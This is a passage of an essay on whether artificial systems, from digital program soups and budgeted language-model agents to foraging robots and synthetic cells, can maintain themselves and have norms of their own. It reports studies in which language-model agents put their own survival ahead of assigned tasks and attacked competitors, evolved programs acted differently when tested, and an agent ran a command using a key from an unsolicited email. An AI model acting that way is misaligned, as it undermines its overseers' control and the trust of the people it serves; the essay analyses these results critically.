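| Completely random programs | 29 million |
| Random programs in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but also favouring one byte that helps to line up the copy | 94,000 |

So the soup needs fewer programs to produce a self-replicator than a completely random search, but far more than a random search with a better mixture of bytes. Random programs change far more bytes at a time than the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only about 1 per cent of the bytes at each step. With the best mixture, that took about 990,000 programs, still fewer than the soup. When they blocked the soup from combining copied pieces into more complex ones, self-replicators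 still appeared but no longer took over. Chance is therefore enough to explain how self-replicators first arise, and interaction explains how they then spread.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task by dividing 524,288 random programs among 32 regions, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was certain to interact with another program in that round, while the others had a 30 per cent chance. The first self-replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later ones copied themselves with only a few bytes and could then also solve tasks.

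In some runs, the formula for choosing partners made a program less likely to interact if it took more steps to solve its task. Cicala and colleagues call this a metabolic constraint, and programs evolved under it to detect when they were being tested and to run more briefly then. But it isn't metabolism in any of Boden's senses, because the steps don't use up a store of energy that belongs to the program, and no part of the program wears out for lack of energy.

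Neither soup contains a program that maintains itself. A self-replicator copies itself over a neighbour but does not repair damage from its own mutations. The whole population does something closer to maintenance, because intact copies overwrite damaged ones. But the population does not produce its own boundaries or the machinery it relies on, since the program length, the pairing rules and the interpreter are all fixed. These experiments show that reproduction can arise without a designer, which is important for the study of evolution, but reproduction does not give the programs organizational autonomy.

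### Agents that have to pay for themselves

Other experiments start with language models, which already have many abilities, and give them a reason to preserve themselves. In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents into a world like Sugarscape, a classic type of simulation in which agents move around a grid gathering a resource they need. According to the summary in *OpenLife*, when resources were scarce, agents could put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and even attack competitors.

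That is a notable result about behaviour, but weak evidence of an intrinsic norm. The agents had learned from human writing, which often describes people fighting over food, and changing the role in the prompt can make a model defend a different system. Death in the simulation was also a rule the experimenters wrote, and the model itself was unaffected when one of its characters starved.

*OpenLife*, which Masumori, Ikegami and colleagues published in June 2026, moved the test out of the simulation. They gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget, and ran them for about twelve weeks. Two agents used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model on a local computer. The agents had no assigned task. Every call to a model cost money, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its account was empty.

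Early on, a timer woke the first agent every five minutes, including at night. Each time, the agent read its notes to find out who it was and went back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval, and the agent named itself "sami" and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self to wake up. Later, agents could set the interval themselves.

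The researchers originally planned for the agents to fund themselves from their earnings. The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of 15 dollars a day. No agent earned income by itself until day 85, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a collection of sami's essays, enough to cover eight hours at the allowance's rate.

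The researchers give two reasons for the failure. The first is that the online world is built for people. Websites require phone numbers and puzzles to keep programs out, so humans had to create the agents' accounts. Humans also repaired failures. The second reason, which is more relevant to agency, is that language models that solved assigned problems well were much worse at finding and solving the problems that mattered for their own survival. The agents were also easy to mislead. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Afterwards, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact.

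The agents' behaviour did change over time. The researchers classified about 10,500 chat messages and called a message spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. At first nearly all the messages were reactions, but spontaneous ones later became the majority. The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart, although they still sounded alike when talking to one another.

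The researchers also rewrote the agents' prompt, so having to survive may not fully explain why the agents seemed more independent. The original instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the records that the agents read. Spontaneous activity rose steeply after that. The researchers say they cannot cleanly separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description. The agents could also learn about the experiment from the internet, and several discussed it.

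This confound is serious because a language model that is told it is a living being will tend to write like one, with or without a budget. The timer is also a problem, because a message can count as spontaneous even when a scheduled wake-up led to it.

The researchers do not claim that their agents achieved closure or autopoiesis, and the dependence analysis supports their caution. The agents wrote their own memory files, and one briefly helped cover its own costs, but people supplied the models, the computers and nearly all the money. An agent with an empty account would have stopped running but remained intact. In Beer and colleagues' terms, the researchers had set an extrinsic limit on viability.

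A controlled version of the experiment could at least separate the effects of the prompt from those of the budget. Some agents would get the original assistant prompt and others the artificial-life prompt, and half of each group would have a limited budget while the other half had unlimited funds. If the artificial-life prompt produced just as much spontaneous activity in agents that could never run out of money, scarcity would not be the explanation. If the agents on a budget became better at staying solvent under both prompts, that would be evidence that the need to stay solvent had changed their behavior.

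## Robots and synthetic cells built to maintain themselves

An AI agent with a budget may pay for its computers, but it does not rebuild them. Some robots and synthetic cells do look after part of their own bodies. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, proposed two design principles that can serve as a standard for judging them:

1. The system must generate its own identity, so that its own activity makes it the distinct system it is.
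2. The system must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings so as to stay within some limit on its viability.

The first principle requires constitutive autonomy and the second requires adaptivity. A designer can meet the second in a weak form by choosing the limit a robot must stay within. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that has to keep moving around a tabletop without falling off. Froese and Ziemke point out that a designer could also require it to stay on one side of the table. The robot would then fail whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

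The first principle is much harder to meet, because a robot can keep a variable in range without keeping itself in existence. Froese and Ziemke expect this difference to matter in practice too. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but doesn't maintain its own switch, so once the switch corrodes, the thermostat can no longer regulate the temperature. An organism also maintains its own regulatory mechanisms.

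### Keeping variables in range

Ashby's homeostat, which changed its own connections until it was stable again, was an early machine of the weaker kind. It met the second principle only for limits that Ashby had set, and it failed the first because a homeostat that never becomes stable is still complete.

Di Paolo gave a simulated robot a similar mechanism in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. The robot has light sensors on its left and right and a network of artificial neurons. Whenever a neuron fires too much or too little, the connections leading into it start to change. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached a series of lights and kept their neurons' firing in range.

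Di Paolo then swapped the two sensors, much as psychologists have given people goggles that distort their vision. The robots at first moved away from the light. This pushed their neurons out of range, so the connections changed, and some robots eventually approached the light again. They also adapted to other disruptions they had never met during their evolution.

That is an impressive response to a new problem, but Froese and Ziemke point out that evolution could also produce a controller whose neurons return to their range while the robot keeps avoiding the light. The range is also a number in a program, and the robot stays intact even if its neurons remain outside it.

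Current work on machine interoception gives robots more variables of this sort. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, as in hunger. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews designs in which readings such as energy, temperature or mechanical strain change what a machine does. A reading that only a technician sees does not count. One proposal subtracts a cost from the usual reward:

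reward = r − λc

Here r is the reward for the task, c is a penalty that grows as the internal variables leave their preferred ranges, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. Suppose that carrying a heavy box earns 10 points but overheats a motor, for a penalty of 4. If λ is 1, the total is 6 and the robot carries the box. If λ is 3, the total is −2 and the robot leaves it.

Candia-Rivera suggests that such a cost may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtracting the cost from the task reward r cannot guarantee this, because a large enough r always outweighs the cost. The designer also chooses the cost's weight, λ, and could set it to zero. Candia-Rivera accepts that embodied AI acts without genuine concern and that its objectives come from outside.

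### Robots that digest food

Energy is a less arbitrary thing for a robot to maintain than a firing rate, since a robot without energy stops. Roboticists in Bristol built a series of robots powered by microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that supply a current. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) report that EcoBot-II ran for 12 days on insects. During that time it moved towards light, measured temperature and sent its readings by radio about every 14 minutes.

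Its successor, EcoBot-III, had an artificial gut. It collected food and water, digested the food and expelled the waste. It ran for 7 days on sludge before a mechanical failure required human intervention (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010, *EcoBot-III*). It could not use any of the energy it took in to mend a broken part, so in Boden's terms it had an energy budget only for its behaviour, not for its body.

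Froese and Ziemke report that EcoBot's makers, Melhuish and colleagues, wanted a robot that recharges only by interacting with its surroundings and whose tasks need more energy in total than it has at the start. The makers did not set out to build a self-producing robot. Ioannis Ieropoulos told Scientific American that EcoBot-III "performs the task we design it to do".

The bacteria complicate the verdict because they are alive. If the robot had to forage to feed them, they would depend on it for food and it would depend on them for power. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the autonomous system would then be this loop of foraging and digestion rather than the robot. But Nave's objection to the swingball player applies here too, since the frame and motors would survive if the loop stopped. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe EcoBot-II as a step towards a robot-microbe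 partnership, which is a better description because only the bacteria rebuild themselves.

### Bodies that can come to harm

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots should have soft, vulnerable bodies. Sensors throughout the soft material would register the body's state, and the robot would act to keep it within safe limits. In animals, feelings reflect how well the body is doing. Man and Damasio think a robot that regulated itself this way might have an equivalent of feelings and come to care about what it does.

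A vulnerable body makes the limits less arbitrary than they are in Di Paolo's simulation, because a tear in the robot's skin is damage whatever number a programmer has chosen. But vulnerability, which a bicycle tyre also has, is not enough to make a body precarious in the tradition's sense. For that, the robot's body would have to depend on the robot's activity all the time, whereas a soft robot can be switched off and stored with little change to its body.

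### Robots that take in parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by adding parts to themselves. Each part is a motorized bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has its own batteries and a magnet at each end, and by itself it can only crawl forwards and backwards.

In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

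The robots could also replace a part. A bar with a low battery pulls in its magnets and drops off. In one test, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh bar, shed the old one, toppled over twice to get into position and lifted the new bar into place. Robots that broke up after crawling off a 30-centimetre ledge sometimes reassembled themselves, but in other attempts the bars rolled away down the ramp.

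Wyder and colleagues say a robot has a metabolism if it grows by its own physical abilities, takes in only energy and parts, and gets no help except from robots made of the same components. Their robots met these conditions physically, but a person at a keyboard controlled every one of them, so the robots were not the source of their own actions, as an agent must be. The researchers also altered the course over 37 attempts, and after the last change the operator formed the first tetrahedron on the sixth try.

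To find out what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, using random commands. The flat shape formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. The team concludes that the bars could grow by themselves even if they acted at random, but the simulation supports this only for the flat shapes.

Even a perfect controller would not give these robots constitutive autonomy. Kant's tree converts what it takes in into its own kind of material, whereas these robots take in finished bars, which they select and arrange but do not make. The bars also don't need the robot in order to last, since a bar left on the floor stays intact.

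### Cells built from a list of ingredients

Chemists have an advantage over roboticists because many of their materials break down on their own. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* describes droplets whose building blocks need a chemical fuel to activate them. The activated blocks soon react with water and become inactive again, so the droplets grow while fuel is abundant and dissolve when it runs out. None of the robots is precarious in this way. But like a candle flame, which is also precarious, the droplets depend on whatever fuel happens to arrive.

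In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) explains how they built it from non-living components. They enclosed a small genome and a commercial set of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins in a simple membrane. The cell feeds on smaller bubbles that contain sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes. A protein in the membrane attracts the bubbles, which fuse with the cell and release their contents into it. The cell divides when proteins crowd onto the membrane and bend it until it splits.

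SpudCells falter after about five divisions. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that by then only about 30 per cent of the cells have a full copy of the genome, which is spread over several pieces of DNA. If that share fell by the same factor at each division, it would shrink by about a fifth each time and reach 9 per cent after ten divisions.

Ribosomes are a more serious problem, because the SpudCell has no genes for building them and uses ribosomes from *E. coli*. By Montévil and Mossio's definitions, the cell may already contain a small closed set, since its DNA encodes the machinery that copies the DNA. But the cell needs ribosomes to make that machinery, and they are like C₅ in Montévil and Mossio's diagram, which contributes to the ring although nothing in the ring maintains it.

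A cell can import some of what it needs and still count as self-maintaining, just as people do even though they can't make most of their vitamins. The SpudCell, however, imports much of the equipment that does its work. It has no genes for processing food and, as Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* reports, no system for breaking down worn-out proteins.

Other laboratories are working on the missing functions separately:

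- *PURE makes PURE* describes reconstituting a protein-making system from proteins that the system itself had made.
- *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* combines the copying of DNA with the production of membrane lipids.
- *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* reports that getting such systems to reproduce their own ribosomes remains challenging.

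Much of this research aims at reproduction and evolution. *PURE makes PURE* treats self-replication and autopoiesis as the same property, and Adamala wants a copying enzyme that makes more mistakes, because the current one is too accurate for SpudCells to evolve. Organizational autonomy requires neither reproduction nor evolution, since a sterile mule has it. A synthetic cell that never divided but kept rebuilding its own ribosomes, enzymes and membrane would be a better candidate for organizational autonomy than a SpudCell.

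### Strings of dust

Hinrichs and colleagues describe dust strings that contain no biological molecules and, unlike a simulation, cannot be paused and restarted later. They conclude that the strings meet the physical conditions for basic autonomy, although the strings lack anything like genes.

The claim that the strings achieve closure is open to doubt. They are a single constraint on the flow that holds them together, so by Mossio and colleagues' standard they lack closure, as do the flame and the Bénard cell.

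Hinrichs and colleagues also tried to measure closure by how much better a system's own past predicts its future than its surroundings do. They tested the measure on mathematical models of convection rolls, which should lack closure, and of a chemical pattern that maintains itself. The rolls scored 0.948 and the chemical pattern 0.988, too small a difference to separate them reliably. Two further measures separated the patterns, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted.

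The researchers suspect the fault lies in the single quantity they tracked, which measured how varied each pattern was but not how it was structured. For now they claim no measured difference in closure, so the case for the plasma depends on their description of how the strings hold together.

### Whether a designed system could have its own norms

If one of these projects succeeded, the robot or cell would exist because somebody wanted it to, so its norms might seem to be the builder's. Froese and Ziemke take this worry seriously and argue that their first principle rules out both direct design and artificial evolution, because in both cases a designer specifies what the agent is. Like Moreno and colleagues, they conclude that researchers can only set up the conditions for an agent to form itself. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI.

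Ikegami and Suzuki extended the 1974 model of autopoiesis so that the links in its ring can move and loose links can join it. The ring then drifts towards higher concentrations of substrate, because it breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from them. The model has no rule for seeking substrate. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own. But the drift is a by-product of repair, and the ring cannot adjust it. In 2009 they knew of no artificial system that both produced itself and regulated its behaviour accordingly, and none of the later systems described here does so.

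The ban on direct design seems too strict. Quanta Magazine describes how John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, strips bacteria down to the smallest genomes that can keep them alive. People decide which genes to remove, yet the bacteria still maintain themselves, and a poison is still bad for them. Glass starts from living cells, whose membranes and ribosomes nobody designed, so the result is only partly designed. But on the organizational account, even a fully designed bacterium, assembled molecule by molecule, would have norms as soon as it maintained itself.

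Self-maintenance would not turn all of a designer's purposes into the machine's own norms. A warehouse owner might build a guard robot that makes its own parts out of scrap metal. A shortage of scrap would be bad for the robot, while a burglary would be bad only for the owner. If the owner handed out scrap after every quiet night, guarding would become useful to the robot only as a way of getting scrap. If it found a better supply elsewhere, it would do better by its own norms to leave the warehouse unguarded. Engineers who want a dependable machine therefore have a reason not to build one that maintains itself.

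### What a convincing demonstration would have to show

Melhuish and colleagues wanted a robot whose work needed more energy than it started with. One could extend that condition from energy to the whole body, so that a self-maintaining machine would have to outlast its original parts. With no operator at the controls, experimenters could test for three things:

- **Replacement.** They would label the original working parts, for example with heavy isotopes in the case of a cell, and then supply only unlabelled raw materials. The system would have to keep working after the labelled parts had worn out, including the parts that make other parts. A SpudCell would fail when its ribosomes gave out. The robots made of bars would fail at once, because they need finished bars.
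- **Precariousness.** They would stop the activity of some copies for a while and then restore the supply of energy and materials. A machine that simply starts up again did not need its activity in order to exist. Some dormant organisms also revive, so the pause would have to be long enough for an inactive system to decay.
- **Regulation.** They would threaten the system's upkeep in a way that nobody had prepared it for, as Di Paolo did by swapping the sensors, and see whether it changed its behaviour in time. In other copies they would first cut the connection between the state of the body and the behaviour. If those copies coped equally well, the behaviour would not be a response to the threat.

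A system that passed all three tests would have norms of its own in the same modest sense as a bacterium, though Corti could still deny that it ought to survive. Synthetic cells are closest to being able to attempt the first test. Engelhart says the Minnesota team is now trying to build ribosomes from genetic instructions, which means making dozens of proteins and RNA strands and getting them to assemble in the right order.

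## Whether autonomy is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree

A synthetic cell that made its own ribosomes but imported its membrane lipids would maintain more of itself than a SpudCell and less than a bacterium. We could call it partly autonomous, or say it has no autonomy until every necessary part is in place. If autonomy comes in degrees, an AI agent that writes its own memory files may already have a little organizational autonomy, but if autonomy is all-or-nothing, the agent has none.

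### Why closure looks like a yes-or-no matter

Montévil and Mossio say that closure normally calls for a "yes or no" answer, because the question is whether the dependences between constraints form a circle. If one dependence fails in the ring of three constraints from their diagram, the ring loses closure entirely, even though the other two dependences remain, because all three constraints will eventually wear out.

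The idea that autonomy has a threshold also fits the argument about norms. If a system has something to lose only when its own activity keeps it in existence, then adding sensors or computing power to a machine that would last anyway does not give it anything to lose.

In practice, though, the yes-or-no answer depends on judgments about amounts. A constraint has to make a difference to a process, and that difference can be large or small. Montévil and Mossio say that one cell's contribution to regulating the body's insulin is negligible, so the cell by itself is not a constraint on the body. Somebody has to decide how small a contribution can be and still count, and that decision could determine whether the constraints form a closed ring.

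Their definition also requires only that each constraint depend directly on one other member of the set, so the set need not supply everything else the constraint needs. A cell that makes nearly all its working parts and one that makes only a few can therefore both contain a closed set.

### Basic autonomy as a lower limit

Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno (2004), in *A Universal Definition of Life*, propose a more demanding threshold, which they call basic autonomy. They describe how matter might reach it in three stages:

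1. In self-organization, a pattern such as a Bénard cell helps to keep itself going, but outside conditions harness the flow of energy that it needs.
2. In self-maintenance, a chemical network starts to produce some of the constraints that control the flow of matter and energy through it.
3. In basic autonomy, the network continuously rebuilds all the components and constraints responsible for its organization, and adjusts them when conditions change.

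The third stage is difficult because making large molecules takes energy, so the network has to couple those reactions to others that release energy. It also has to avoid bursting when water flows in, and to coordinate many processes in space and time. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues conclude that a system needs at least three kinds of component:

- a membrane of its own making, which controls concentrations and exchanges with the surroundings
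- catalysts, which control how fast reactions go and help to regulate them
- energy currencies, which carry energy from reactions that release it to those that need it

On this view, a cell needs at least two energy currencies. One, such as the molecule ATP, dissolves in water. The other, such as a difference in proton concentration across the membrane, powers transport. The system crosses the threshold of basic autonomy only when all three kinds of component work together. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* adds that basic autonomy has an interactive side as well as a constructive one, so a system at the threshold already has some agency.

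Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues argue that basic autonomy is still not life. Such a system could grow and divide, but it could not reliably pass on improvements and would get more brittle as it became more complex. They think life also requires open-ended evolution, which needs molecules that store hereditary information. They admit that it is hard to say what we would call a system with basic autonomy if we found one in a test tube or on Mars.

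Ruiz Mirazo (2014) places the first autonomy at the step from vesicles (closed lipid bubbles) to protocells, in which a self-amplifying chemical network is coupled to membrane assembly. Laboratories are now trying to make systems around this step. Etxeberria and Ruiz-Mirazo (2009), in *The challenging biology of transients*, point out that such in-between systems make it even harder to define life. They also make a sharp threshold for autonomy harder to defend, since a network might make its membrane but only some of its catalysts.

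### What can vary above the threshold

Autonomy can vary by degree in at least four ways. One is how much of itself a system makes. For example, if two cells each rely on 100 kinds of constraint, one might make 95 of them and the other 60.

A second dimension along which autonomy can vary is the number and variety of the constraints a system maintains. In *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution* (2009), Rosslenbroich proposes that the major innovations in evolution typically made organisms more independent of their surroundings. A later book chapter by Rosslenbroich, *The Concept of Biological Autonomy* (2014), reports Thomas Fuchs's comparison between a mimosa plant, which reacts directly to touch, and an animal, which can amplify a signal, compare it with others or remember it, so that its response is less predictable from the stimulus.

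The third is the range of disturbances a system can survive. Some organisms survive extreme drying by becoming dormant, and revive when they get wet. Rosslenbroich distinguishes this robustness from keeping a variable steady, because the organism survives by changing its state. Robustness also depends on the threat. A system that withstands many large disturbances can be very fragile to a different, apparently smaller one.

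The fourth measure of autonomy is how far a system depends on other systems. Some cyanobacteria can live on light, water, air and a few minerals, while a person has to eat other organisms. Such a cyanobacterium is more autonomous than a person by this measure, but less autonomous by the number and variety of its constraints.

Moreno (2017), in *¿Qué significa hoy la idea de autonomía para la Biología?*, argues that dependence on others does not count against autonomy. Organisms must act on their surroundings to survive, and those surroundings include other organisms. When two of them happen to help maintain each other, the relationship tends to last. Moreno therefore treats interdependence as a consequence of autonomy and criticizes biologists who equate autonomy with self-sufficiency. The argument is right about ordinary ecological relationships, since no organism supplies its own energy.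 It is less convincing for an organism that relies on another for its membrane, because the membrane is part of what autonomy was supposed to explain.

Autonomy can have a threshold and still come in degrees, just as boats either float or sink but those that float differ in how much cargo they can carry. A system might have to maintain the constraints it depends on to count as autonomous at all, and autonomous systems might then differ in robustness or variety. The threshold can be blurred without being arbitrary, as it is for a boat slowly taking on water. On this view, a machine below the threshold does not gain organizational autonomy by becoming more versatile.

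### The trouble with symbiosis

Montévil and Mossio hold that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints has closure. This rule works badly when the dependence extends beyond one organism. Aphids live on plant sap, which is poor in several amino acids they need, and *Buchnera* bacteria inside the aphid make those amino acids. The bacteria have lost many genes, including those for making membrane lipids, and cannot live outside their host. If the aphid and the bacteria form one closed system, neither has closure by itself under this rule.

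Montévil and Mossio see a serious problem in how often organisms depend on one another. Because of this dependence, most individual organisms would lack closure, so closure could hardly be what distinguishes organisms.

Part of their answer is that closure requires direct dependence. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone needs the hunters, but several processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body. The dependence is therefore indirect, and the group does not count as a single closed system. By the same reasoning, the aphid may still count as a closed system in its own right, because its own ribosomes have to assemble the amino acids into proteins. But the test depends on where a contribution comes in a chain of processes, not on how badly the organism needs it.

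For partners that do depend on each other directly, Montévil and Mossio replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity they call the tendency to closure. They choose a small volume of space V inside one partner and let K(V) be the number of dependences in it that belong to the larger closed system. They then enlarge the volume and record the increase:

δK = K(V + δV) − K(V)

Suppose one cell contains 200 dependences and its neighbour 150, with 5 more shared between them. As the volume grows to include the first cell, K rises to 200. It levels off at the cell's edge, then rises to 355 once the volume includes both cells and their shared dependences. A boundary is where δK falls sharply. Montévil and Mossio expect a free-living cell with a nucleus to have a higher tendency to closure than a cell in an animal, and a film of bacteria to have a lower one than a single bacterium.

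This preserves the individual cells but makes closure partly a matter of degree. The count also depends on the description, because Montévil and Mossio allow biologists to group all the proteins that help with folding into one constraint, which would change K without any change in the cell. Biologists also need to know roughly where the cells are before they start.

Blood vessels consist of many cells, and no single cell gives a vessel its shape. Montévil and Mossio argue that cells constrain an animal's body only in groups, so a cell can have its own closure within the larger closure of the body. They call the two closures levels of organization.

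### Viruses, organs, colonies and ecosystems

A virus particle outside a cell is a conservative structure, like a crystal, because it does nothing to maintain itself. Inside a cell, whether a virus counts as self-maintaining depends on where the threshold is set. In some viruses, the genome also serves as messenger RNA, which the host's ribosomes use to make an enzyme that copies the genome. The genome and the enzyme each help to produce the other, so they look like a very small closed set. They fall far short of basic autonomy, because the host supplies the ribosomes and the energy currencies.

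An organ is a large part of a closed system rather than a closed system itself. Surgeons can keep a donor heart beating outside the body for hours by pumping blood through it. The pump and its operators do what the rest of the body used to do. The heart's cells continue to maintain themselves for a time, but the heart as a whole makes few of the constraints it needs.

Writers in this tradition disagree about insect colonies. Stapleton and Froese count an ant colony as a collective agent, and Rosslenbroich reports Thompson's view that a colony can be autonomous although its boundary is social and territorial. Moreno sets a stricter standard. Organisms that maintain one another may form what Moreno calls a second-order closure, whose parts are already closed systems, but they have second-order autonomy only if the functions of the whole form a hierarchy under a regulatory centre, as they do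 in a multicellular animal.

An ant colony probably fails that test, since no ant or group of ants directs the rest. But the test is questionable, because Barandiaran and colleagues deny that an agent's regulation should come from a central controller. If a colony cools its nest when the nest gets too hot, the lack of a central controller seems a poor reason to deny that the colony is regulating itself.

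Ecosystems are weaker candidates for autonomy, though Montévil and Mossio mention them as a possible further level of organization. Species depend on one another in large part for food, which contributes indirectly, like the hunters' catch. To qualify, an ecosystem would need constraints that its organisms maintain collectively and that directly maintain one another.

### Measuring autonomy in bits

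A numerical measure could replace some of these judgments. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed one based on prediction. Let Sₙ be the state of a system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Their measure is:

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ : Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure therefore gives the improvement in predicting the system's next state that comes from knowing its present state, for someone who already knows the recent history of the environment. The number m sets how far back that history goes. In the simplest case, m is 0:

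A₀ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ)

Here H is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four simple devices, each with two equally common states, show how the formula works:

| Device | Uncertainty if we know only the environment | Uncertainty if we also know the device's state | A₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp that copies the position of a wall switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
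| Coin tossed at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock pendulum that alternates between left and right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp with a button that reverses it, pressed at random half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure sensibly gives no credit for obeying the environment or for behaving randomly. The lamp with the button is harder to interpret, because its next state depends on its present state and the button together. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such joint effects are a problem. When the system fully controls its environment, they leave the environment out:

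A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ : Sₙ)

The lamp with the button scores 1 bit on the first formula and 0 on this one, because its present state alone does not help predict the next. When system and environment influence each other, observation may not show which caused a correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore also define a causal version for systems whose internal workings are known.

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied the measures to programs that learn from rewards. One program had to reproduce a repeating pattern that was sometimes hidden. When the pattern was hidden more than half the time, the program relied more on its memory, and A₀ made up most of the information that determined its next state. Another program moved around a grid collecting food. Its autonomy score fell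 as it approached the best strategy, because the location of the food increasingly determined where it went.

Memory also makes degrees of autonomy hard to measure. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) evolved small neural networks to follow a path. Networks that had to remember what the turn signals meant scored about 1 bit, and those that did not scored about 0. But that bit probably came from earlier signals, so it might vanish if the calculation included more of the past. With a long enough history, the measure might pick up only random noise. Albantakis argues, however, that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether.

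Neither formula measures self-maintenance. The pendulum gets the highest possible score for a two-state device, although it does nothing to build or repair the clock. Someone applying the formulas must also specify the boundary between system and environment, which an organism is supposed to determine for itself. Albantakis says that the study does not address self-maintenance or metabolism, since the networks stay fixed while they act. These measures could help compare how two organisms control their behaviour, but they cannot establish that something is autonomous in the organizational sense.

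### Two proposals from 2026

*A Matter of Time* replaces a single scale with a partial order, in which some organizations can't be ranked against each other. It starts from a model of a cell in which processes of fabrication and assembly depend on one another, and deletes particular relations to obtain simpler organizations. One organization ranks below another if deleting relations from the second produces the first. For example, if the full organization has relations a, b and c, deleting a leaves b and c, while deleting b leaves a and c. Both results rank below the original, but neither ranks above the other.

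The paper uses the order to separate four conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints that make it up
- goal-directedness, in which it maintains what keeps it viable
- agency, in which it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its interaction with its surroundings accordingly
- open-endedness, in which it can rebuild its own norms and its ways of sensing and acting

According to the paper, these are not rungs on an evolutionary ladder. The proposal explains why it can be pointless to ask which of two organisms is more autonomous. It still has thresholds, because each relation in a diagram is either present or absent. By requiring anticipation, it also sets a higher standard for agency than the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which does not mention it. The simulated bacterium that wanders off when its metabolism slows would count as regulating its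 behaviour under their definition, but it does not obviously anticipate anything.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, place organisms and machines on a continuum of problem-solving ability. They describe each by its "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium's goals extend to the local sugar concentration over a few minutes, while a person may work to stabilize food prices in the next century. The light cone's several dimensions can vary separately, so a honey bee may navigate over long distances without planning far ahead. Pezzulo and Levin also list autonomy at several scales, from cells to whole bodies, among five principles that engineers could borrow from biology.

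They support the continuum with embryology, which shows no moment when an egg cell suddenly acquires a mind. That is a reasonable argument about minds, but it has little bearing on whether self-maintenance has a threshold, because the egg is already a living cell that maintains itself. The light cone also applies to anything that holds a variable near a set point, including a thermostat. It measures how large a system's goals are, while the question in the organizational approach is whether those goals are the system's own.

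### The five cases compared

*A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, although their norms have different origins. Comparing the five cases condition by condition shows such differences better than a total score would. The flame is precarious but cannot regulate itself, while the robot regulates its charge but is not precarious. Counting each as half an agent would hide which condition each one lacks.

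The verdicts below follow the organizational account. The flame lacks closure only if its heat and draught count as a single constraint. Whether the language-model agent lacks norms is also disputed, because on Butlin's account learning could provide them.

| Condition | Candle flame | Thermostat | Bacterium | Recharging robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precariousness | Yes. It goes out if its heat stops vaporizing wax. | No. It stays intact without power. | Yes. Its parts break down if its chemistry stops for long enough. | No. A flat battery leaves it complete. | No. Its files last while it is switched off. |
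| Closure of constraints | Probably not. It seems to have only one constraint. | No. Its parts affect one another but do not build one another. | Yes. Its enzymes, ribosomes and membrane maintain one another. | No. A factory makes its parts. | No. It revises its notes, but people maintain the model and servers. |
| A boundary of its own | Partly. Burning creates its edge, but nothing encloses it. | No. People decide what belongs to it. | Yes. It makes its own membrane. | No. People built its frame. | No. It is unclear whether the notes, model or servers belong to it. |
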